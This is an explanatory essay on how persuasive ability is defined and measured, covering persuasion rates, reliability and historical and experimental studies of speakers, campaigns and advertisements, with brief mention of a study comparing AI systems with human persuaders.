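# Measuring persuasive ability in human speakers and AI systems

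## What persuasive ability is and how an effect on an audience is estimated

Persuasive ability is the capacity of a speaker, a text or an AI system to change what an audience believes or does. Teachers of rhetoric have described it since classical Greece. Economists, political scientists and psychologists began measuring it later, using advertisements, election campaigns, charity appeals and, recently, conversations with chatbots. Measuring it has proved harder than describing it, largely because a message often moves an audience by only a few points on a 100-point scale, while the people in that audience differ from one another by tens of points. Below, "persuader" means the person or AI system trying to change a view, and "persuadee" means the person who holds that view.

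### What counts as persuasion

Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* adopts from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe five features that clear cases of persuasion share. The attempt succeeds, the persuader intends it, the persuadee has some freedom to refuse, the influence works through communication, and the persuadee's mental state changes, whether or not their behaviour does. Taking a roommate's textbook is therefore not persuasion, and getting it by threatening eviction is a borderline case.

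A definition of persuasion used for measurement should include failed attempts, because a researcher who counted only successes could not tell how good anyone was at persuading. In ordinary speech, by contrast, persuading someone means succeeding. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence from economics and neighbouring fields, defines a persuasive communication as any message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. This includes information as well as emotional or stylistic appeals, but excludes payment and coercion. A persuasive effect is then the average change in an attitude or action that a message or conversation causes, and it can be zero or negative. Persuasive ability is the effect a persuader would have on average, including failures.

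Aristotle distinguished persuasive skill from success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he defined rhetoric as the ability to see what is possibly persuasive in each case, and compared the orator to a physician, who can master medicine without healing every patient. Some audiences are too biased or stubborn for anyone to persuade. The comparison also suggests testing an orator as one would test a physician, over many cases and against the outcomes of similar untreated patients.

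The size of a persuasive effect doesn't show how the persuader produced it. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they don't agree on what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some define it as influence that bypasses the target's reason, some as trickery and some as pressure. Each definition has trouble with some cases. For example, "hidden influence" fits a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate because patients then agree more readily, but it doesn't fit nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. If one person moves ten points after a guilt trip and another moves ten points after a sound argument, both add the same amount to the average effect, so anyone who wants to know whether a persuader manipulates has to read the conversations.

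Persuasive ability is distinct from eloquence and fame. Eloquence is a quality of the wording, and an audience can admire a speech without changing its opinions. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* discusses style in its third book, separately from the three means of persuasion in the first two: the speaker's character, the listener's emotions and the argument. Fame brings a speaker a larger audience and a reputation that predates the speech. Aristotle confined the art to what speakers supply through the speech itself, and a test of ability has to do something similar by giving persuaders comparable audiences and withholding their names. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments comparing AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. They paired strangers in a text chat and did not tell persuadees whether their partner was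 a person or a machine.

### The comparison behind an effect

In 1912 an advertiser named Shryer published the response rates of his own classified advertisements. Each carried a code that customers quoted when they replied, so he knew how many orders came in through each one. He still could not tell how many orders the advertisements had caused because, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out, he did not know how many of those customers would have bought from him anyway.

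In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) define the effect of a message using potential outcomes. Y(1) is what a person does after receiving the message, and Y(0) is what the same person would do without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody ever observes both terms. Comparing people who heard a message with people who did not is a poor substitute, because people choose what they listen to. Fox News viewers, for example, vote Republican more often than non-viewers partly because more of them were Republicans to begin with.

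Random assignment solves this problem for groups, but not for individuals. If chance decides who receives the message, the control group's average estimates what the treated group would have thought without it. Comparing one group's answers before and after the message doesn't isolate its effect, because opinions shift with the news, extreme first answers tend to be more moderate the second time, and some people give the answer they think the researcher wants. A control group that answers the same questions twice is subject to the same influences. An active control group, which has a similar experience without the persuasion, is better still. Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs chat with an AI system about a neutral topic.

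The estimate is then the treated group's mean minus the control group's mean, with a correction for any difference between the groups at the start:

effect = (treated mean after − control mean after) − b × (treated mean before − control mean before)

Here b is the slope that relates later attitudes to earlier ones. Suppose the treated group moves from 51 to 58 and the control group from 50 to 52. The treated group ends 6 points higher but also started 1 point higher, so with a slope of 0.8 the effect is 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 percentage points (pp). In a large randomised study this adjustment hardly changes the estimate. Its main use is to reduce noise, because most of the variation in people's attitudes after a conversation was there before it. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points and correlate at 0.75 across the conversation, the adjustment reduces the unexplained standard deviation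 to about 20.

An average effect of 5 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by five points or that one person in ten moved by fifty. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Coppock (2019) claims in *Persuasion in Parallel* that everyone responds to persuasive information by updating in the same direction and by about the same amount, in which case the average describes most of the audience fairly well. Jun and Lee reanalysed studies of media and political behaviour and found effects that varied a great deal between people. They may both be right, because Coppock's claim concerns attitudes and Jun and Lee's largely concerns votes. An equal shift in everyone's opinion changes the votes only of people who were already close to switching.

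### The persuasion rate

For actions that people either take or do not take, economists often rescale the effect. The persuasion rate estimates the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it, apart from a factor of 100 to turn it into a percentage, as

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the treatment group and C is the control group. yT and yC are the shares of each group that take the action, eT and eC are the shares that receive the message, and y0 is the share that would take the action without any message. Researchers who cannot observe y0 use yC instead, which causes little error when few people in the control group receive the message or when the message has a small effect. The formula assumes that a message converts a fixed fraction f of the unconvinced people it reaches. The share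 of a group that acts is then y0 + e × f × (1 − y0), and subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's leaves f as the only unknown.

In an experiment that Gosnell published in 1926, 3,000 voters received a card reminding them to register and 2,700 did not. Registration was 42% in the first group and 33% in the second. If the card reached everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, f = 0.09/1 × 1/0.67, or 13.4%. The rescaling changes the figure far more in a hypothetical example from the same survey. Mailers raise turnout by one percentage point, but only 10% of the treatment group received one and 80% of the population would have voted anyway, so f = 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

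One percentage point and 50% describe the same mailers, but only the 50% figure depends on the assumption that the people the mailers reached were like everybody else. Jun and Lee show that without this assumption f is not, in general, the persuasion rate of any population. It can even exceed one. For example, suppose half of a town would vote anyway, and a campaign reaches a fifth of the town, all of them non-voters, and gets every one to the polls. Turnout rises from 50% to 70%, and the formula gives 0.2/0.2 × 1/0.5, a persuasion rate of 200%. Jun and Lee conclude in the published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the usual measure often overstates the true rate.

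They propose reporting a range. If assignment is random and the message dissuades nobody, the rate for the whole population is at least (yT − yC)/(1 − yC). For the mailers, this lower bound is 0.01/0.2, or 5%. If the researcher knows only how many people received a mailer, the upper bound is 100%, because the researcher cannot tell from the data how the nine-tenths who were not reached would have responded. When the message reaches everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group, the two bounds are equal and no range is needed. This is a good reason to run experiments in which the researcher can see who read what, and it is one reason why studies of conversations can usually report plain percentage points.

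### Ability as a latent trait

A mean difference or a persuasion rate belongs to a particular message, on a particular issue, before a particular audience. Ability is a disposition behind many such results. Nobody sees it directly, and researchers have to infer it, as examiners infer a student's grasp of algebra from answers to questions. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent trait. In the simplest model each outcome is a sum:

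outcome = overall average + persuader + message + issue + audience + chance

The persuader's term measures ability, but the effects of the other terms can easily be mistaken for it. A speaker who argues only for popular causes, or only before sympathetic crowds, will have an excellent record whatever her ability. If she never argues for anything else, no analysis can separate her contribution from the issue's. Adding the terms together is also a simplification, because some people are persuasive on housing but not on immigration. Unless a study has each person speak on both, that difference ends up in the chance term.

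*An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, 2022) applies the statistics behind standardised tests to persuasion. Item response theory models the probability of a correct answer as a function of the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The paper replaces the student's ability with the listener's openness, and the question's difficulty with the argument's. When openness equals difficulty, the chance of persuasion is 50%, and when openness is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73%. A second version of the model adds a number for how sharply each argument divides listeners, which distinguishes an argument that appeals strongly to one group but not another from one that appeals mildly to everyone.

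This works only if each listener responds to several arguments and several listeners respond to each argument. Few data sets of real persuasion meet this condition. The largest of the three that Kornilova and colleagues used covered 7,067 advocacy email campaigns and 63,795 recipients, each with a record of 15 to 100 emails. Even so, they treated speaker and argument as one unit, because the two are hard to separate in written material. An experimenter can do better by having many persuaders argue the same set of issues with randomly assigned persuadees. Hackenburg and colleagues did this. They modelled the persuadee's attitude after the conversation using the attitude before it, the issue, the experimental condition and the number of conversations the persuadee had already had, with a separate adjustment for each persuader and each persuadee.

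### Noise, reliability and the overstatement of top scores

A sound design still leaves chance. Suppose that the true effects of different persuaders have a standard deviation of τ (the between-persuader standard deviation), that each persuader holds n conversations, and that single outcomes scatter around the persuader's true effect with a standard deviation of σ. A persuader's score is the average over n conversations. It equals the true effect plus an error whose variance is σ²/n, and because random assignment keeps the error unrelated to the true effect, the two variances add:

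variance of observed scores = τ² + σ²/n

Reliability is the share of that total which reflects real differences:

R = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

R is also the expected correlation between the same persuaders' scores in two independent rounds of equal length, so a second round provides a direct check on it. If true effects and errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a persuader's true effect is the group average plus R times the difference between the persuader's score and that average. This adjustment, called shrinkage, removes a tenth of the difference when R is 0.9 and nine-tenths when R is 0.1.

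Suppose 50 speakers in a hypothetical contest each hold 20 conversations. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 pp, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 pp. Each speaker's standard error is 20/√20, or about 4.5 pp. The sampling variance is therefore 20 and the true variance is 1, so reliability is 1/21, or about 0.05. The observed scores have a standard deviation of √21, or about 4.6 pp, and the best of 50 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer will therefore look about 10 pp better than average. Multiplying that lead by the reliability shrinks it to an expected true lead of about 0.5 pp, and there is roughly a three-in-ten chance that the winner is actually below average.

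This problem isn't visible in the table of results either, because the top scorer would still appear about 10 pp above average if all 50 speakers were exactly equal. Over many contests, subtracting the known sampling variance from the observed variance would recover τ² (21 − 20 = 1). But with 50 speakers the observed variance is itself uncertain by about 4 in either direction, so one contest of this size cannot establish that the speakers differ at all.

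More conversations per speaker help, slowly:

| Conversations per speaker | Reliability | Apparent lead of top scorer | Expected true lead of top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 10.3 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 100 | 0.20 | 5.0 pp | 1.0 pp |
| 400 | 0.50 | 3.2 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 1,600 | 0.80 | 2.5 pp | 2.0 pp |

A true spread of 1 pp is a fairly generous assumption, since Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the spread within their groups of human persuaders at about 0.7 pp. They estimated each persuader's effect both with and without shrinkage, which is sensible because the two methods err in opposite directions. Shrinkage can hide an exceptionally persuasive speaker by pulling her estimate towards the group average. Without shrinkage, a one-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly identify two or three of 50 equally persuasive speakers as exceptional.

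Telling two particular speakers apart is harder than ranking a field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each speaker needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

conversations. With σ at 20 points and δ at 1 pp, that comes to roughly 6,300 each. At 14 minutes apiece, the median length in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, one speaker would be talking for nearly 1,500 hours. Because δ enters as a square, a difference of 5 pp needs only about 250 conversations each, so large gaps between individuals are within reach and small ones are, for practical purposes, not.

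Data that cannot identify the best speaker in a group can still show a difference between two groups. If the 50 speakers, with their 1,000 conversations, are compared with a second group of the same size, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.9 pp. The comparison would then detect a true gap of 2.6 pp four times in five.

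## Evidence from history and the field on speeches and individual speakers

Stories about great orators usually rest on crowd size and what happened afterwards, without a comparison group. Such a group is hard to find for famous speakers because they choose where and when to speak, they bring an organisation with them, and reporters carry their words to people who weren't there. Political scientists and economists have still found a usable comparison for a few of these speakers.

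### Presidential addresses

The political scientist George Edwards compiled hundreds of opinion polls to see whether recent American presidents had changed public opinion. He concluded in *On Deaf Ears* (2003) that they typically had not, and that even the "great communicators" among them usually failed to win support for the policies they cared about most. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Clinton and Health Care* (2012), he examined Reagan and Clinton closely as tough cases for his thesis because both were known as effective communicators and easily won re-election. Reagan couldn't shift opinion on aid to the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Monkey Cage's *What Can Presidential Speeches Do?* (2011), a summary of this research, adds that support for more defence spending fell soon after Reagan argued for it.

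Edwards had polls from before and after the speeches but no group of Americans whom the speeches had not reached. The journalist Kevin Drum raised this objection in a post quoted in The Dish's *Is The President's Bully Pulpit Overrated?* (2012), saying that nobody knows whether the presidents would have done any better by keeping quiet. If support is slipping and a speech stops the decline, the speech may have had a considerable effect even though polls from before and after it show no change.

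The fall in support for defence spending may also have been a response to the budget itself. The Monkey Cage notes that opinion on spending often moves in the opposite direction to government policy. Some people who wanted a bigger defence budget in 1980 had got one a few years later, and could reasonably tell a pollster that it was now big enough. Reagan's speeches may have made the fall slightly smaller.

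Edwards's data are good evidence against the belief that a president can greatly change public opinion with a speech, since a ten-point swing would show up in any poll. They are much weaker evidence about small effects. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people each has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a single pair of polls taken before and after a speech cannot distinguish a two-point effect from no effect. Averaging many polls reduces this noise, but there is still no comparison group.

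### Hitler's campaign appearances

*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tests whether the Nazi vote rose faster in places where Hitler had spoken than in places where he had not. Edwards lacked such a comparison, which was possible here because Hitler could speak in only one place at a time. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his public speaking, and the March 1933 election, he made 455 public appearances with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

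They counted a county as visited if its main town lay within ten kilometres of an appearance since the previous election. From the change in the Nazi vote there, they subtracted the change in a similar county that he had not visited. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two counties. It assumes that the Nazi vote would have changed by the same amount in both had he stayed away.

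Selb and Munzert first estimated how likely Hitler was to visit each county. Large electorates, earlier visits and an appearance by Goebbels, the party's second speaker, all made a visit more likely. So did a nearby airfield, once Hitler began campaigning by aeroplane in April 1932. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had almost the same predicted probability of a visit, and dropped those without a close match. Hitler tended to visit places where the Nazi vote was due to grow more slowly, so without the pairing, the estimated effect of his visits on the Nazi vote was consistently lower.

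| Election | Counties compared | Estimated effect on the Nazi vote (pp of eligible voters) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | 150 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| April 1932, presidential runoff | 52 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| July 1932 | 320 | −2.3 | 0.9 |
| November 1932 | 168 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| March 1933 | 72 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Only the presidential runoff shows a clear gain. Selb and Munzert offer a plausible explanation. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew to 21 appearances, so the effect of his speeches had little time to fade and little competition. But the estimate comes from 52 counties, and the loss in July 1932, when the party made its greatest advance, is statistically just as strong. Hitler's oratory alone would not explain why his speeches helped the party in the runoff and lost it votes three months later. It seems safer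 to attribute both results partly to chance.

An effect on votes may also come from something other than persuasion. Turnout rose between 1928 and 1930, but by 2.4 percentage points less in the visited counties than in the counties they were paired with, and this seems to have hurt the Communists. Selb and Munzert link this to the organised violence that accompanied Nazi events. If frightened Communists stay at home, the Nazi share of the votes cast rises without anyone changing their mind. This is one reason to measure votes against the whole eligible electorate, as Selb and Munzert did.

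The design accounts fairly well for the choice of where Hitler spoke, but less well for party organisation and the press. Selb and Munzert accounted for Goebbels, whose schedule tended to duplicate Hitler's, and for estimated local party membership. They had no nationwide record of what other parties did, or of the leafleting and sabotage that a study of Bavaria found on both sides before Hitler's visits. Their estimate therefore combines the effects of a visit and everything it set off locally. If newspapers had carried the speeches nationwide and moved every county equally, the comparison would have missed that effect. Selb and Munzert think this unlikely, because the public media were mostly hostile to Hitler before 1933, the party's own national paper sold poorly and the German press was regional. They left a ten-kilometre buffer around visited areas to catch effects that spread to neighbouring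 areas.

County-level results also dilute a speech's effect on its audience. Suppose a rally drew 10,000 residents of a county with 100,000 eligible voters, that half of them already supported the Nazis, and that the speech won over one in ten of the others. That would be impressive for a single speech, but it would add only 500 votes, or half a percentage point. In four of the five elections, half a point is no larger than the standard error. The 1930 estimates for individual communities may reflect such a local effect. They are 2.4 pp within five kilometres of a speech and 1.0 pp within ten, though neither is clearly different from zero. Selb and Munzert therefore have good evidence that local exposure to Hitler's speeches does not explain a rise of some 35 points in the Nazi vote, but they could not observe how a speech affected undecided people in the hall.

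A campaign could avoid the bias that comes from choosing where its candidate speaks by randomizing the itinerary. Selb and Munzert describe a 2012 study by Shaw and Gimpel, who got a candidate for governor of Texas to agree to this in 2006.

### Father Coughlin's broadcasts

Radio reception provides a better natural experiment than a travel schedule, because hills block signals regardless of local politics. Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest whose weekly programme had about 30 million listeners in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 and attacked him bitterly in 1936. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) calculates how strong the signal from Coughlin's stations was in each county, and how strong it would have been over flat ground. Counties with the same flat-ground signal but different actual reception differ mainly in the terrain between them and the transmitter.

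A signal stronger by one standard deviation lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 pp. It also raised regular listening by 12.1 pp. From these two figures Wang derived a persuasion rate. Those whom Coughlin could win over were Roosevelt's voters, an estimated 70.7% of the total had there been no programme:

f = 2.4 / (12.1 × 0.707) = 28%

In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang compared the 28% rate with about 11% for Fox News and a typical range of 6% to 20% for news media. The evidence for an effect on votes is stronger than the evidence for the 28% figure. The rate has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 46% and includes the Fox News figure. The listening data come from an April 1938 poll that asked people to recall their habits before the 1936 election and recorded their location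 only by state. The 70.7% is a prediction for counties with the weakest signal in the data. Roosevelt's actual share was 58.4%, so using 70.7% as the baseline would mean that one radio programme lowered his share by 12 points across the counties studied.

Wang used several methods to separate the effect of the broadcasts from the effect of where the transmitters were placed. Coughlin's transmitters had hardly changed since 1933, so nobody had sited them to hurt Roosevelt. Exposure to other national stations, which did not carry the programme, had no comparable effect. Comparing pairs of neighbouring counties that would have had similar signals over flat ground gave estimates of 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Wang also examined what happened when Coughlin turned against Roosevelt. In 1933, about two-thirds of his references to Roosevelt were favourable and none were hostile, while in 1936 almost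 four-fifths were hostile and none were favourable. Counties with good reception turned against Roosevelt over the same years.

Coughlin also ran a weekly newspaper, but hills didn't block the post as they did radio signals, so the newspaper is unlikely to explain a difference that follows the terrain. Local organising is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the broadcasts may have prompted it. Places with stronger reception were later more likely to form branches of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

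It is less clear how much of the effect came from Coughlin's skill as a speaker. Contemporaries admired his voice, but he also had a priest's authority, and the persuasion rate rises to 38% in the most Catholic quarter of counties. He offered simple remedies in the middle of the Depression, week after week, to people who chose to tune in. Hitler appeared only once in two-thirds of the counties he visited between elections. This difference in exposure probably explains some of the gap between the two results, and neither study provides evidence that Coughlin was the better orator.

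### Atatürk's visits

Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the first president of Turkey, visited about a quarter of the country's towns and cities between 1923 and 1938 to promote his reforms. One reform replaced Arabic and Persian words with "Pure Turkish" ones. Turkish first names are ordinary nouns, so Assouad (2021), in *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building*, could use birth certificates to measure how many parents chose names in the new language. To account for Atatürk's choice of destinations, she excludes the districts he had planned to visit and compares those where he stopped along the way with nearby districts he passed through without stopping.

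A visit raised the share of Pure Turkish names by 0.45 percentage points, or 7% of the earlier level. The effect grew to almost 1.5 points after fifteen years and disappeared after twenty-five. This growth is surprising, since one would expect a speech to have its strongest effect in the first weeks. Assouad attributes most of the effect to People's Houses, cultural branches of Atatürk's party that spread the new names further. Visits made towns more likely to open one. Because the houses were a large part of how the visits worked, subtracting their contribution would remove most of the effect.

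Names changed more where Atatürk had talked with local notables, and hardly at all where he had only addressed a crowd. The meetings were not randomly assigned, so towns with an educated elite may simply have been readier for the reform. Still, the pattern makes it harder to credit the changes to his power over mass audiences.

Naming a child is a bigger commitment than answering a survey, but the parents were not necessarily convinced. The regime was authoritarian, and in her 2023 summary of the study Assouad lists sincere belief, hope of a career and fear as possible reasons for choosing such a name. Kurdish areas took up the names faster in the short run, which suggests that at least some families acted out of fear.

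Assouad's 2020 version, *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building*, compares Atatürk with a second speaker, which is very rare in this literature. Atatürk was more effective than his prime minister, İsmet İnönü, at getting people to use the new language. The two men differed in office and prestige as well as in skill, so the comparison shows that it mattered who came, but not why. The subgroup findings also deserve some caution, because Assouad reported in 2020 that places with an old nationalist club did not drive the effect, but in 2021 that the effect was stronger in such places.

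### Debates with a vote before and after

A televised debate removes several of these difficulties. The studio audience hears both speakers and can vote immediately, before anyone has time to read a newspaper. In *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes* (1998), the Danish rhetoric scholars Christian Kock, Charlotte Jørgensen and Lone Rørbech studied a series of such debates in which the audience voted on the issue before and after. This let them look for features of style and argument that distinguished the debaters who gained votes from those who lost them.

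The shift in votes measures changed positions, which makes it better evidence than applause. But it depends on both debaters, so a weak opponent can produce the same shift as a strong performance. It also depends on the issue. A side can gain more from an hour of debate if its best arguments are unfamiliar, and a side that begins with 80% of the room has few people left to convert. To separate a debater's skill from the effect of the side they argued, the producers would have had to assign sides at random.

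Chance also affects the result of a debate. Suppose that 16 people in an audience change their vote, ten in one direction and six in the other. The winner has a net gain of four votes, but if each of the 16 had tossed a coin, the net gain would have had a standard deviation of four. One debate can therefore rarely identify the better debater. A series of debates can suggest what successful debaters have in common. Kock and his colleagues called their study exploratory.

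### Differences between individual speakers

One great advantage of studying less famous people is that several speakers can face the same task. The public defender's office in Las Vegas assigned felony cases to its lawyers at random, so no lawyer could build a good record by picking easy clients. Abrams and Yoon used this random assignment in *The Luck of the Draw* (2007) and found substantial differences between lawyers that case characteristics could not explain. Defenders with ten years' experience reduced average prison time by 17% compared with those in their first year.

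This is strong evidence that it matters which lawyer a defendant gets, but weaker evidence about persuasion. Most American criminal cases end in a plea bargain, so a shorter sentence can come from finding a flaw in the police report, knowing what a particular prosecutor will accept, or advising a client to take an early offer. Sentence length reflects all of a lawyer's skills combined, and arguing well before a judge or jury is only one of them.

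Door-to-door fundraising is closer to pure persuasion, since the solicitor has a few minutes and the householder either gives or doesn't. Landry and colleagues (2006), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Charity*, sent solicitors to nearly 5,000 households in North Carolina. Some solicitors offered a lottery ticket in return for a gift. Households gave more to women whom independent raters had judged more attractive, and a difference of one standard deviation in attractiveness affected giving about as much as the lottery did. Solicitors therefore differed in how much they raised, but this difference had little to do with argument and would disappear in a text conversation.

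Some people also give because refusing a solicitor in person is uncomfortable. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier tested this in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012) by leaving a flyer that announced the solicitor's visit a day in advance. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by between 9% and 25%. When it included a "do not disturb" checkbox, giving fell by between 28% and 42%. A solicitor who is hard to refuse can therefore collect more donations without improving anyone's opinion of the charity.

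John Antonakis, a psychologist who studies leadership, and his colleagues break charismatic speech down into tactics that people can learn, such as metaphors, stories, contrasts, rhetorical questions, expressions of moral conviction and an animated voice. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011), Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti randomly assigned 34 middle managers to training in these tactics or to a control group, and asked their co-workers to rate them three months later. They also filmed 41 business students giving a speech, trained them, and filmed the same speech again six weeks later. Across the two studies, training raised ratings of charisma by about 0.6 standard deviations.

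Those outcomes are impressions of the speaker. The second study had no control group either, and most people improve at a speech they have given before. In *"Just Words? Just Speeches?"* (2022), Antonakis, d'Adda, Weber and Zehnder measured what listeners did. They hired temporary workers to prepare fundraising letters and randomly varied the speech the workers heard beforehand. Those who heard a charismatic speech produced about 17% more than those who heard an ordinary one, similar to the effect of a strong financial incentive. In laboratory games, a more charismatic speech raised contributions to a common fund by up to 19%, but the effect depended on the setting.

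The 2022 study is the best evidence that style alone can change behaviour. But the workers had already agreed to do the job, so the speech only had to increase their effort. Persuading someone to give up an opposing view is a different task, and a speaker who is good at motivating willing workers may be only average at it.

### Campaign contact and canvassing

Many election campaigns have let researchers randomise whom they contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, visits and advertising with nine of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero average effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

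They found two exceptions. Campaigns had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in identifying voters who might care. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect faded before the vote. This fits the one gain in the Hitler data, which came from a six-day campaign that ended with the vote.

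Broockman and Kalla have also produced some of the best evidence of lasting persuasion. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) reports a randomised trial with 501 voters in South Florida, in which 56 canvassers talked to voters for about ten minutes each. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect it with the experience of transgender people. Voters' attitudes to transgender people improved by more than Americans' attitudes to gay people did between 1998 and 2012, and the effect lasted at least three months. Canvassers who were not transgender also succeeded.

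The effect was smaller in a later, larger study, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first of its three experiments, on immigration, conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. When canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging one another, attitudes shifted by 0.08 standard deviations, and the shift lasted at least four months. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be about 2.4 pp.

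These results are compatible with an average effect of zero for election campaigns. In a general election, most voters already know which party they prefer and need little more than the party label on the ballot to choose. They have probably heard the canvasser's points already and will hear the other side's before voting. Attitudes towards a group of people aren't tied to a party label in the same way, and few voters had ever discussed them at length with a stranger who listened. The outcomes also differ, since attitudes can shift two or three points on a scale without changing any votes. Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI systems with human groups that included professional canvassers, on outcomes where people's views had more room to change than in a presidential election.

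Both canvassing studies provide more evidence about a technique than about talented individuals. The arguments-only result suggests that the content of a conversation can determine whether it works at all. Neither study had enough conversations per canvasser to rank the canvassers reliably.

### Selection on success

Historians remember Hitler and Atatürk as orators partly because both men came to power. Agitators who spoke just as well for movements that collapsed have no biographers to record where they spoke. Choosing speakers by their success, like picking the top scorer in a noisy contest, selects for favourable circumstances as well as ability.

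Suppose that speaking ability accounts for a tenth of the variation in political success, and that party, timing, money and luck account for the rest. The correlation between ability and success is then √0.1, or about 0.32. Among politicians three standard deviations above average in success, roughly one in 740, the expected speaking ability is 0.32 × 3, or just under one standard deviation above average. About one politician in six speaks at least that well. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true share, but if it is anywhere near that low, a list of history's most successful speakers contains few of its most persuasive ones.

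The studies of Hitler, Coughlin and Atatürk compare places that got the speaker with places that did not. Isolating the effect of the person would require observing the same occasion with a different speaker. The ban on Hitler's public speaking from 1925 comes closest, because the party had to campaign without its main speaker. Attendance at its meetings fell and it did badly in several state elections. Those results strengthened the view that the party would give the authorities no trouble even if Hitler were free to speak. Bavaria lifted its ban more than a year before the election of May 1928, and the party still won less than 3% of the vote. Its breakthrough came in 1930, after the Depression had begun. The historical record cannot show how the party would have done that year with a merely competent speaker leading it.

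## Randomised experiments on how much messages differ

An experimenter, unlike a historian, can show different messages to similar people in the same week and measure how much the choice of message matters. An average effect doesn't show this. If campaign advertisements move voters by 1 percentage point on average, every advertisement might move them by one point, or half might move them by two points and the rest by nothing. Choosing advertisements carefully could double a campaign's effect in the second case but would make no difference in the first. The useful figure is therefore the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, excluding sampling noise.

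### Advertisements in the 2016 presidential election

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements on 34,000 people. The experiments ran during 29 weeks between March and November 2016, using current advertisements and representative samples of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Respondents were randomly assigned to watch one campaign advertisement, two, or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. They then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

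On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the effect on votes could easily be zero. Coppock and his colleagues looked for conditions under which advertising works better, but found little evidence of any. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and candidates' own advertisements worked about as well as those of outside groups. Effects in the most contested states were similar to those elsewhere.

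They concluded that the small average effects do not hide large effects on particular people or from particular advertisements. The data support this, but are less informative about moderate differences between advertisements. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects on voting intentions was 2 percentage points, almost three times the average effect, but chance would produce this much apparent variation about 7% of the time if all the advertisements were equally effective. The experiments are therefore compatible with the advertisements being equally effective and also with the best one being several times as effective as the average.

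The weekly samples were too small to settle this. With 250 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 4.5 pp before any adjustment for party or background. Estimates this noisy can also mislead if only the significant ones are published. Coppock and his colleagues found that if journals had done this with the results on candidate ratings, readers would have seen a handful of large effects, most of them in the wrong direction. The largest positive one, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, was 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average. Theorists could then have explained why those advertisements had succeeded or backfired, when most of the differences were probably noise.

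### An archive of 617 advertisements

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses enough data to estimate the spread much more precisely. It covers every eligible experiment that the testing company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. These 146 experiments tested 617 video advertisements on about half a million respondents. Because the set is complete, neither journals nor campaigns could have filtered out the disappointing experiments.

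Respondents watched either a campaign video or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to 0–100.

| Election | Advertisements | Mean effect on vote choice (pp) | True standard deviation between advertisements (pp) | 95% interval for that standard deviation |
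|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 137 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.90 to 1.99 |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 189 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
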